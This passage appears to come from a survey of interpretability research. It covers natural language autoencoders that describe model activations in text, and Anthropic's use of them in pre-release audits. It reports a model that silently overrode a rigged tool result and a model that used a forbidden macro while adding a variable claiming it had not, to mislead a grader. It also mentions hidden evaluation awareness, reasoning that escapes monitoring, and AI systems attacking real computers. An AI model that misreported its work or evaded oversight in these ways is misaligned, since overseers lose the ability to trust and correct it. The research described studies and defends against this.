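The other alternative keeps the autoencoder but replaces its sparse code with language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second model, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. The loss is the squared error between the original and the reconstruction, as in an ordinary SAE, and training does not change the model under study.

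Both parts start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. For the three Claude models in the main evaluations, that layer was two-thirds of the way through, so the whole lens is about five-thirds the size of the original model.

Simply copying the model produces a verbalizer that writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as if it were a token. Training therefore has two stages:

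1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many passages, each cut off at a random token. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation at that token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning rewards those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

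Explained variance was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. The descriptions also became better at conveying information that the researchers knew the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 percent in accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test.

Anthropic used NLAs to audit new models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLAs' descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote a word in it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

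In another case, a tool had been rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To help test this, the researchers used a graph of SAE features, in which a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem.

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The NLA described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

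NLAs also picked up signs that a model was treating a situation as a test, even when it didn't write that it was. The researchers described activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. This rule magnifies errors, because a false alarm rate of one token in a thousand would flag about 5 percent of responses. In ordinary coding sessions it flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making test scenarios more realistic reduced the measured signs, as expected if the NLA was detecting something real.

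Describing activations in text also introduces assumptions. The first stage teaches the verbalizer to describe an activation as a summary of the preceding text, and the style of those summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through the second stage. The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could pass information in a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of a hidden code.

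The verbalizer made many false statements. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text did not mention. Its statements were more often right when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Removing a true statement usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

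These checks work because a researcher can compare a claim about the input with the input itself, but there is no such text for checking a claim about what the model was planning or suspected. A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive from the situation even if the activation contained no trace of one. A similar concern is why the tuned lens was not trained on the true next token. An SAE cannot invent a king or a motive, but someone may give a latent the wrong label, and the SAE can miss a concept for which it has no latent.

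Editing the descriptions provides some independent evidence. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of an unfinished rhyme, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then dropped its rabbit rhyme about half the time. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. The same kind of edit, from "reward" to "penalty", made the model more likely to follow the user's request. A random vector had less effect. As with SAE latents, such an edit shows that a direction can influence the output, but not whether the rest of the description is accurate.

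### Where the laboratories are putting their effort

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with measurable progress on concrete tasks. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being evaluated, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods. The team had not given up SAEs altogether, since it released the successor to its Gemma Scope that December.

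Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and this work produced many of the first SAEs for language models. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems, and developers need to find out why. Another is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which could make problems harder to catch from the text alone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

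The team wants to catch unwanted behaviour during training and in use, and to find its causes afterwards. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
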